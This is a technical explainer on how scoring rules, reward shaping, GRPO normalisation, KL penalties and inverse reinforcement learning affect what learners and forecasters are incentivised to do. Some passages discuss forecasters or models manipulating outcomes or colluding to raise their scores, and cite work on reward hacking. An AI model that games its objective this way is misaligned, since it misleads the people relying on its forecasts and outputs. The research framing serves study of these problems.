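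In tests of a 4-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which fell short of 90% at the highest target. Its calibration was comparable to RLCR's at this size, and a 30-billion-parameter version was overconfident less often than its RLCR counterpart.

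### Repairs and their costs

A forecaster who considers her influence on events can gain from manipulating them, but a training procedure can leave that influence out. Suppose a developer repeatedly fits a new forecast to the results that followed the previous one. Starting from 0, the forecasts for the first restaurant are 0.3, 0.42, 0.468 and so on, approaching 0.5. A survival bonus changes none of these steps, because the developer fits each forecast to results that have already happened. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several procedures of this kind lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions.

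The protection can fail if something else selects forecasts by their total score. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or that developers might keep the highest-scoring of several models. Either process could favour manipulation even if no single training step rewards it.

Boeken and colleagues instead change the score. They subtract the part that rewards predictability, which leaves only the divergence between the forecast and the probability it produces. For the Brier score this is (p − q)². The scorer doesn't know q, but two independent results under the same forecast are enough for an unbiased estimate. If x₁ and x₂ are those results, coded as 1 or 0, the forecaster receives

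−(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p),

which has an expected value of −(p − q)². In the restaurant examples, her best reports are then 0.5 and 1/3, both accurate.

Divergence scoring works only if the same situation occurs at least twice under the same forecast, which is impossible for a single election or bank run. If the forecasts depend on an action, the scorer needs at least two results for each action. It also does not protect against outcome-only terms. With the survival bonus of 0.25, the first restaurant's forecaster would report about 0.64, while the true probability would be about 0.56.

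A forecaster can also make a separate prediction for each possible response to her forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 1/2. In their simplified example, the outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, so no single forecast can be accurate. But the forecaster can accurately predict no outbreak with distancing and an outbreak without it. This works only if the forecast affects the outbreak solely through the government's decision, and not, for example, by making people stay at home before the government acts.

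Conditional forecasts bring back the problem of the two projects, because the forecaster can lie about one action to make another more likely. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. In 2011, Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues proposed that the decision maker choose at random and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. The expected score is then the sum of the scores for all actions, so the forecaster gains nothing by shifting the probabilities. But the decision maker must sometimes take actions that look bad, and taking an action that had a 1% chance multiplies its score by 100.

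If the decision maker can measure utility, Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding the forecaster with that utility plus a small proper score. The score gives the forecaster a strict incentive to forecast accurately for the chosen action, which utility alone does not. It must be too small to outweigh the difference in expected utility between any two actions, so the decision maker needs to know in advance how small that difference could be.

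Hudson's proposal avoids specifying utilities by having at least two forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. Each receives her own score minus the average score of the others, as in Metaculus's Peer score. The subtraction removes the reward for making events predictable, because an easier question raises everyone's score equally.

In the example with two projects, suppose the manager uses the more favourable forecast for each project. If both forecasters report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the manager funds B and both score 0. If one forecaster instead reports the true 0.5 for A, the manager funds A. That forecaster then gains 0.3² = 0.09, and the other loses the same amount. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium, but honesty is. Hudson proves that the manager takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only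 zero-sum scores can achieve this.

Hudson also tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training took account of each forecast's effect on the decision. Under an ordinary score, forecasts eventually became less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Under zero-sum scores, accuracy and utility both kept rising. The main theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and it doesn't establish a strict incentive to be honest about actions the decision maker doesn't take. Results were similar in a version of the experiment where two differing predictions from the same model competed, but Hudson leaves a general proof for forecasters with different information to future work.

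## If incentives are unchanged, what still changes in training?

Two training signals can rank every policy identically and still train a learner differently. The ranking determines which policy is best, but the learner has to find that policy from an arbitrary starting point, with a limited number of noisy attempts. Adding a term that leaves the incentives unchanged can still affect which actions the learner tries, how fast it improves, and whether it makes any progress before training stops.

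### Shaping as a different starting point

Q-learning is a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the learner shifts this estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state.

Wiewiora proved that two Q-learners make matching updates if they go through the same experiences, one with shaping rewards and the other with the potential added to its starting estimates instead. The earlier example shows why. A learner in state A can quit for 0.5 or move to B and finish there for 1, with γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 5. The table shows how the estimates change with α = 0.5.

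| Move | Shaped learner, starting from 0 | Unshaped learner, starting from Φ |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 → 1.25 | 2 → 3.25 |
| Finishing from B | 0 → −2 | 5 → 3 |

For the move to B, the shaped learner's target is its shaping reward, 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and its estimate moves halfway there, from 0 to 1.25. The unshaped learner gets no reward, but its estimate for B is already 5, so its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Its estimate moves halfway from 2 to 4.5, reaching 3.25, so it also rises by 1.25. The two learners' estimates change by equal amounts at every later update too, so they always differ by exactly Φ(s). Since that gap is the same for every action in a state, any learner that chooses by comparing estimates behaves the same way in both cases. This includes Boltzmann learners and the common "ε-greedy" ones, which take the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random choices.

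Shaping therefore works like initial guesses, which affect what the learner tries, as the fee of 20 did for the delivery robot. A learner that keeps trying every action eventually corrects its guesses and reaches the same policy, but the time this takes can vary greatly. Wiewiora cites earlier results on searching for a goal in an environment without chance, where the search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting estimates are too low, but only polynomially if they are optimistic.

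Reward shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting estimates only if the potential is fixed. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no choice of starting estimates reproduces the effect of a potential that changes during training.

### Adding a constant to the potential

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that adding the same number to the potential of every state except the final ones can determine whether a learner succeeds, even though it doesn't change which of those states have higher potential.

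If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update after a move compares Q₀ with R + γQ₀, where R is the shaped reward. The move's estimate rises only if R is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Ideally, this happens only for moves that increase the potential. But in a task with a reward of −1 per move before shaping and Q₀ = 0, even a good move's estimate doesn't rise unless its shaping reward exceeds 1.

Subtracting a constant from the potential everywhere except at the end can correct this. With γ = 0.95, subtracting 20 adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the reward for every move before the last, which offsets the penalty, and adds 20 to the reward for the last move. The discounted total of these additions is 20 however long the episode lasts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

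Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid where the learner had to reach the opposite corner. When only the goal gave a reward, they tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, each with several constants. For each starting estimate, only the matching constant led to the best route within 250,000 training steps. When every move gave a reward of −1, only the matching constant helped, but the learner learned quickly in some runs and not at all in others. The extra 20 applied to the last move of every episode, even when the time limit ended it, and some learners kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

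The constant also mattered for learners that use a neural network instead of a table. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and each step carries a penalty of 1, the constant that cancelled the penalty gave the best results. In Cart Pole, where the learner gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, constants that raised the reward for ordinary steps kept performance close to zero.

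### Two potentials and a strip of lava

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared potentials that favour different states. Their learner must cross a small grid and pass through the one gap in a wall or a strip of lava to reach a goal. Touching the lava ends the episode without reward. The learner sees only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and has no memory. It trains with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly.

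One potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another is minus the length of the shortest open path. A third added reward, which is not a potential difference, rewards progress and does not penalize moving back, as in the bicycle experiment. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their main comparisons in advance and ran each condition ten times, for 160 runs in all. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher number.

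| Added reward | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Payment for progress only | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |

On the lava task, learners without shaping mostly failed because they never found the gap. The shortest-path potential leads through the gap, while the straight-line potential often points at the lava. The benefit was clear with the small view (p = 0.007) but borderline with the large one (p = 0.0499).

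The straight-line potential also led to more deaths early in training. With the large view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Both potentials are scaled to −1 at the start and are 0 wherever an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total whether the learner dies or succeeds, but a new learner has not yet learned what it loses by dying. Under Wiewiora's equivalence, a negative potential is the same as a pessimistic starting estimate for every state except the final ones, which initially favours ending the episode.

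With the small view, three of the ten shortest-path runs on the wall task never learned and went in loops until time ran out. The potential gives a small positive reward for every step spent far from the goal, and in these runs the undiscounted rewards were higher for looping than for succeeding. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a constant of 1 to the potential, which turns this reward into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so the reward for staying far from the goal does not alone explain the loops.

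### Subtracting a baseline

PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, which sample an action, see what return follows, and change the policy's parameters by

(return) × ∇log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of the sampled action and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases a quantity fastest. A good return makes the action more likely. In practice, developers subtract a baseline b from the return first. If b does not depend on the action, it contributes nothing to the average update, because

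Σ π(a) b ∇log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a). The rest follows because the probabilities sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This is the same constant-expectation principle, applied to an update instead of a return.

A baseline does change how much the updates vary. Suppose the delivery robot chooses between the long road, worth 9, and the short road, which we treat as always worth 8 even though its outcome depends on luck. The robot takes the long road with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is its only parameter. When both roads are equally likely, ∇log π is 0.5 for the long road and −0.5 for the short one.

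| Baseline | Update after the long road | Update after the short road | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | −4 | 0.25 | 18.1 |
| 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20 | −5.5 | 6 | 0.25 | 33.1 |

With no baseline, the robot becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, and it learns that the long road is better only because the push towards that road is slightly stronger. The robot needs 289 samples to bring the standard error of the average update down to the size of the average itself. With a baseline of 20, which amounts to the fee from the first example, it needs 529, and with a baseline of 8.5, every update is exactly right.

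Potential shaping is a baseline too if the method weights each action by the sum of the rewards that follow it, because shaping lowers that sum by Φ(s) for every action in state s.

PPO estimates its baseline with a second network, the critic, which predicts returns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that if the critic's predictions were lower by exactly Φ(s), shaping would cancel out of every update, much as it does in Wiewiora's proof. But a new critic has to learn this offset from a small view, although the potential depends on the learner's position on the whole map. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that this may cause the loops, but they did not test it.

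### What GRPO subtracts and what it divides by

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, needs no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and gives each response the advantage

(reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

If one of four responses is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the mean leaves 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Adding 5 to all four rewards also raises the mean by 5, so these differences stay the same. A term that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels in every group, not just on average, so even the course of training is unchanged.

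The group mean is not quite a proper baseline, because it includes the response's own reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless because it shrinks every update by the same fraction. With G responses, subtracting the group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other responses.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each prompt gets. For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. Dividing by it gives improvements on that prompt a weight of 2 if p is 50% and about 4.6 if p is 5% or 95%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

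If the model trained on only one prompt, the weight would change only the speed of learning. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its prompts, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Suppose a small change to the parameters would raise the success rate on a 50% prompt by 0.6 points and lower it on a 5% prompt by 0.5 points. Without the division, the total is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so training pushes the parameters towards the change. With it, the total is 2 × 0.6 − 4.6 × 0.5 = −1.1, so training pushes them in the opposite direction.

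The division also changes which final policy is best. According to Bay and Yearick, with large groups it makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average of p. A model that solves each of two prompts 55% of the time has a higher average success rate than one that solves them 98% and 10% of the time. But GRPO's objective, summed over the two prompts, is higher for the second model (3.50 against 3.34).

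The effect is weaker in small groups, because a group whose responses are all right or all wrong has no variation and produces no update. With eight responses, 66% of groups for a 5% prompt contain no correct answer. When these groups are counted, the weights become about 1.9 for the 50% prompt and 2.5 for the 5% prompt, which still reverses the choice in the example, but only narrowly. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured both effects in actual training with groups of eight. The scaling factor was about 17% larger for hard prompts than for easy ones, but hard prompts produced an update only 2.1 times per run on average, compared with 5.3 times for easy ones.

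The extra weight can help. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with a separate parameter for each, so no prompt could interfere with another. After 150 steps, the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts was 99% with the division and 88% without it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo a designer's attempt to keep a bonus small. In *Tev* (2026), an agent on a long task earns a bonus for partial progress. If every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in this bonus, and the division cancels the bonus's weight. A bonus worth at most 0.01 then affects training as strongly as one worth 1. *Tev* treats this as safe only because its bonus measures true progress exactly.

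GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one, which encourages long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues remove both divisions in a version they call Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers became much shorter while reasoning performance held up.

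### Why a total of zero is not enough

Rewards that telescope to zero over a response can still change the model. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a two-token example. If the potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, the tokens earn 1 and −1. The total is zero, but a method that weights each token by its own reward makes the first token more likely and the second less likely.

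Suppose the first token could be X, which leads to a potential of 1, or Y, which leads to a potential of 0, and the final reward is the same either way. If each token is credited only with its own reward, X gets 1 and Y gets 0, so training favours X even though it leads to no better outcome. If each token is instead credited with the sum of rewards from that point on, X gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as Y, because the later shaping rewards sum to −1. The shaping theorem is about returns, so its guarantee applies only if the update also uses returns.

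Singh and colleagues tested rewards for individual solution steps in 1,668 training runs on six models. One method cuts a solution into segments, estimates the chance of success at each cut by sampling several continuations, and rewards each segment by the change in that estimate. In one experiment, they shifted these rewards to sum to zero within each solution before adding them to GRPO's advantages. When the added rewards had a weight of 1 or less, accuracy was within 3 points of ordinary GRPO. With a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower. The added rewards kept pushing training in a direction that should have improved accuracy, so Singh and colleagues suspect that training optimized them too strongly.

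These rewards also use computing power. In another experiment, the model trained with them had a small lead of 1.5 points over the one trained without them after an equal number of updates. But the sampled continuations made up 91% of all generated text, so for the same amount of text the model with these rewards received 50 updates instead of 584 and ended 14.3 points behind.

### Reward scale and the reference model

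The scale of the rewards matters once developers add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The training signal is then

E[R] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy π from the reference π₀, and β is the weight of the penalty. To double the whole signal, a developer would have to double β as well as R.

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short proof of the formula given earlier for the best policy. Let π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z for each response y, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the training signal gives

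E[R] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the divergence. The divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt multiplies exp(R/β) by the same factor for every response. Z is multiplied by that factor too, so it cancels.

Under the best policy, the odds between two responses are their odds under the reference model times exp(reward gap ÷ β), so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model gives a better response 10% of the time and a worse one 90% of the time, the rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. The best policy then gives the better response 23% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 45%, and tripling them raises it to 69%. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation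 in Post-Training* (2026) notes that behaviour can change quite suddenly when the reward gap divided by β passes a threshold, which in this example is ln 9, or about 2.2.

GRPO's division removes the overall scale of the rewards before they are weighed against the penalty. Doubling every reward therefore has no effect, but two responses with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 carry as much weight against the penalty as two with rewards of 1 and 0.

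Developers can also weaken the penalty by periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if training reaches the best policy each time, training against k successive references is equivalent to dividing β by k. In the paper's experiments, replacing the reference and lowering β led to similar scores from the reward model. But replacing the reference produced significantly better responses by the true reward, because the result also depended on the path training took.

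## How much of a reward can be recovered from behaviour?

An observer who sees only behaviour cannot detect a change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same. Suppose an analyst watches the delivery robot every morning to work out what its designer rewards. The fee of 20 on the robot's first decision affects none of its choices, so the analyst cannot learn whether the designer charges it, however many mornings they watch.

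This limits inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the costs that an optimal controller minimises can be inferred from how it controls a system. Researchers now use inverse reinforcement learning to study animal behaviour and to obtain rewards for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify.

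The analyst needs a behavioural model, which describes how the agent turns its reward into a policy. Three models are common. Under the first, the agent is optimal. Under the second, it is Boltzmann-rational, so it is more likely to choose better actions. Under the third, maximum causal entropy, it maximises its return plus a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its choices, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

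### A test for whether data suffice

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that maps each reward to what an observer with unlimited data would see. The invariance partition of f sorts all rewards into groups, with R₁ and R₂ in the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). Unlimited data identify the group but not the reward within it. A purpose, such as finding the best policy, is another function g of the reward. The data suffice for that purpose if

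f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards, so that any member of the group serves equally well.

For example, suppose the analyst sees that the robot always takes the long road. Both the original reward and the one with a bonus of 8.5 for parking produce this behaviour, so they belong to the same group. If the owner only wants to know which option is best, either reward will do. But if the long road closes, the short road is better under the original reward (8 against 0 for parking), while parking is better under the other (8.5 against 8). The owner can't work out from the analyst's data which of these two remaining options is better.

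The table gives the results for one fixed environment, when the analyst has unlimited data and knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the correct behavioural model. Skalse and colleagues proved the first four descriptions of what stays unknown. The last row and most of the verdicts come from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

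| What the analyst observes | What stays unknown about the reward | Enough to find all the best policies? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values (the expected return of each action in each state) | Successor redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational policy with known β | Successor redistribution and potential shaping | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum-entropy policy with known entropy weight | Successor redistribution and potential shaping | Yes | Yes |
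| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Yes | No, except with one state and two actions |
| Optimal policy that may leave out some optimal actions | More than the row above | No | No |

The rows are ordered so that each observation is a function of an earlier one. For instance, a Boltzmann-rational policy depends only on the optimal Q-values, so rewards with the same optimal Q-values produce the same policy. The last row is the weakest because the analyst cannot tell a tie from a preference. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

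In practice, analysts see episodes, not whole policies. An agent that takes every action with nonzero probability eventually visits every state it can reach, but an optimal agent may never enter some of them. Analysts can then infer little from its behaviour about the rewards in those states, except that they do not make visiting worthwhile.

### Why mistakes are informative

A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 takes the long road on 73.1% of days, takes the short road on 26.9%, and stays parked on 0.009%. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these frequencies is the difference between the options' values. The long road is therefore worth ln(73.1/26.9) = 1 more than the short road and about 9 more than parking, which are the true differences. A robot that made no mistakes would take the long road every day, whether parking was worth 8.9 or minus a million, so we couldn't recover the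 size of these differences from its choices.

Noise helps here because how often each mistake occurs depends on how much reward it loses. If a robot instead chose at random on one day in ten and optimally on the others, it would take the two worse options equally often, and its mistakes would not show which was worse.

The argument also relies on unlimited data. The Boltzmann-rational robot parks about once in 11,000 days, so an analyst would wait 30 years on average to see it park. If β is unknown, the frequencies still determine the ratios between the differences, but not their scale.

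### Proof for the maximum-entropy model

Cao and colleagues consider an agent that maximises the expected discounted sum of f(s, a) + λH. Here f(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, H is the entropy of the agent's choice in that state, and λ is a known weight. Let V(s) be the highest total the agent can expect from state s, and let Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(S′)], where S′ is the next state. The best policy is then

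π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(S′)].

The analyst can observe everything on the right except V. It remains to show that the behaviour places no restriction on V.

Choose any function v of the states and define a reward f by the last formula, with v in place of V. We have to check that an agent with this reward would follow π. Because the probabilities of the actions sum to 1, the agent's true value function satisfies V(s) = λ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Substituting the new f and writing g = (V − v)/λ gives

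exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(S′)]).

The right-hand side is an average. If M is the largest value of g, no term in the average exceeds exp(γM), so M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, M cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest value of g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the agent follows π.

Two rewards that explain the same policy can therefore differ in the choice of v. If the choices are v₁ and v₂, the rewards differ by potential shaping with the potential v₂ − v₁, averaged over the next state. The only other possible difference is successor redistribution, because f contains only average rewards. With n states and k actions there are nk average rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent probabilities. This leaves n numbers free, which matches the one value of v for each state.

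The free numbers correspond to a real ambiguity between present and future rewards. In the earlier example with states A and B, the learner receives 1 for finishing from B. With γ = 0.9, it would behave identically if it received 0.9 for moving to B and nothing for finishing, so its behaviour cannot show whether it values finishing or just getting to B. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods tacitly resolve this ambiguity by treating v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent does not look ahead. Observing agents with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can remove most of the ambiguity.

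The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the result to tasks of fixed length with continuous states and actions, such as the joint angles and motor forces of a robot arm. They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of episodes exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes to the rewards of state–action pairs that occur with probability zero. Successor redistribution does not arise because their rewards depend only on the state and action.

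They also show how quickly the estimate improves with more demonstrations. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and no combination of the features amounts to potential shaping. Once there are enough demonstrations, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so four times as many halve the error. The error measure counts mistakes more heavily the more they affect behaviour.

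### What a forecaster's reports reveal about her scoring rule

A similar question arises in forecasting, and we derive the answer here from the outcome-only theorem and its converse. Suppose an analyst knows what a forecaster believes, perhaps because the forecaster is predicting draws from an urn whose contents they can both see. The analyst wants to find out which strictly proper scoring rule determines the forecaster's pay.

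If the forecaster always maximises her expected score, she reports her belief q under the Brier score, the log score and every other strictly proper rule. We therefore cannot tell from her reports which of these rules is used to score her, and all of them belong to one group of the invariance partition.

Now suppose she makes Boltzmann-type mistakes, choosing each possible report p with probability proportional to exp(βS(p; q)), where S(p; q) is its expected score and β is known. We can then calculate the difference between two reports' expected scores from their relative frequency. If two rules lead to the same frequencies at every belief, their expected scores differ by an amount that does not depend on the report. By the converse proved earlier, the rules differ by an outcome-only term. Such a term never affects the frequencies, so noisy reports determine the rule only up to an outcome-only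 term. If β is unknown, a positive scale factor is also undetermined.

For example, suppose a forecaster with β = 20 believes the chance of rain is 0.7. Under the Brier score, she reports 0.51 about 1.1 times as often as 0.9. Under the log score, that ratio is 4.9. Under the spherical score, she reports 0.9 more often than 0.51, by a factor of 1.4.

For a smooth proper rule on a yes-or-no event, the analyst needs to observe the forecaster at only one belief. If she believes q and reports p, her expected score changes with p at the rate (q − p)G″(p). The analyst can therefore recover G″(p) from the frequencies of her reports at every p except q, and fill in G″(q) by continuity. This determines the rule up to a term that depends only on the outcome.

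### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

So far the analyst has known how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and they look for pairs of a planner and a reward that produce the observed policy. Any reward can belong to such a pair, because the planner could ignore it and always output that policy. The table gives four explanations of a robot that always takes the long road.

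| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the highest expected return | 10 at the depot |
| Chooses the lowest expected return | −10 at the depot |
| Ignores the reward and takes the long road | 0 everywhere |
| Chooses the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot in fact does, 0 otherwise |

Watching the robot elsewhere does not help to separate the first two explanations, since they make the same predictions in every environment.

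When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The last two explanations add only a few lines to a description of the policy, so they are about as simple as possible. The second explanation only adds two minus signs to the first, so it is about as simple as the first.

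For the robot, the first explanation is simple too. For a person, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable explanation is far more complex than the policy alone, because it has to separate preferences from biases and measure each bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest.

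This ambiguity could lead a machine that tries to help to choose a bad policy. Whatever policy it follows, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible under any policy and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It holds because, for any policy, the loss under a reward R plus the loss under −R equals the gap between the best and worst returns under R, so one of the two losses must be at least half that gap. In the robot's case the gap is 9. Taking the long road loses 0 under R and 9 under −R, and taking the short road loses 1 under R and 8 under −R.

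### Replies to the objection

To infer a person's reward from behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann propose building "normative assumptions" into the learning method, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people share such assumptions because people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. For example, when a chess player leaves the queen undefended, spectators assume the player made a mistake rather than wanted to lose.

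Asking people what they want is useful, but answering a question is also behaviour, and treating the answer as evidence requires an assumption about the speaker's honesty and self-knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

Other researchers have tried to make the planner more realistic. Some add known biases by hand, such as risk aversion or a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which errors in the model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and making the model more accurate reduced the errors in the reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step but ran into serious practical difficulties. Learning it from tasks with known goals would also require assuming that people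 plan the same way when their goals are unknown.

Both sides agree that behaviour alone cannot determine the planner. They disagree only about how much this matters, which depends on how accurate the assumed planner has to be.

### How wrong can the model of behaviour be?

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error. Skalse and Abate therefore work out which errors are harmless. Suppose the analyst assumes the agent follows the model f, but it follows g. If the true reward is R₂, the analyst sees the behaviour g(R₂) and infers some R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂). The error is harmless if every such R₁ serves the analyst's purpose as well as R₂ does.

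| Assumed model | Tolerated errors when the analyst needs the best policies | Tolerated errors when the analyst needs the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are always the most probable and every action is possible | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong entropy weight |
| Optimal | None | None |

An analyst who only needs the best policies can thus use the Boltzmann model even when it fits the behaviour fairly poorly. Suppose the robot takes the long road on 60% of days, parks on 30%, and takes the short road on 10%, perhaps because its battery is unreliable. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that the long road is better than parking by ln 2, or 0.7, and better than the short road by ln 6, or 1.8. The analyst identifies the best choice correctly but puts the other two in the wrong order. If the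 only error is in β, all the differences are wrong by the same factor and the ranking is still correct.

Assuming optimality is much riskier. If the robot takes the short road by mistake one day in a hundred, an analyst who assumes it never errs has to conclude the two roads are equally good.

This gives a partial answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. An analyst can recover the best policies in a fixed environment without knowing the exact planner, by assuming only that the agent takes its best actions most often. This assumption rules out, for example, the planner that minimises return. But systematic biases can violate it. If a smoker who wants to quit smokes on most days, the analyst will infer a preference for smoking.

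The model can also be wrong about the agent's situation. If the long road was closed on the days the robot took the short one, an analyst who thinks both were open will draw the wrong conclusion. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that errors about which options were available can be catastrophic.

Skalse and Abate also find that small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Potential shaping can produce such errors. Suppose the robot's true discount factor is 0.9 but the analyst assumes 0.89. One reward that fits the robot's behaviour under this assumption gives 890 for reaching the halfway point of the long road and −989.89 for going on to the depot. With a discount factor of 0.89, the long road is worth 890 − 0.89 × 989.89 = 9, as it should be. With the true factor of 0.9, the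 same reward makes the long road worth −0.9, so a robot trained on it would do better to stay parked. The robot's behaviour does not rule out this reward, though a method that prefers small rewards would avoid it.

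## What do preference comparisons leave open in a reward model?

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires someone whose behaviour is worth learning from. People often find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one, so developers of language models collect judgements instead. They show a person two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. One number per prompt stays undetermined, however many comparisons they collect.

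### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength and assumes that a judge prefers option i to option j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers usually write each strength as the exponential of a score. The probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x is then

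P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

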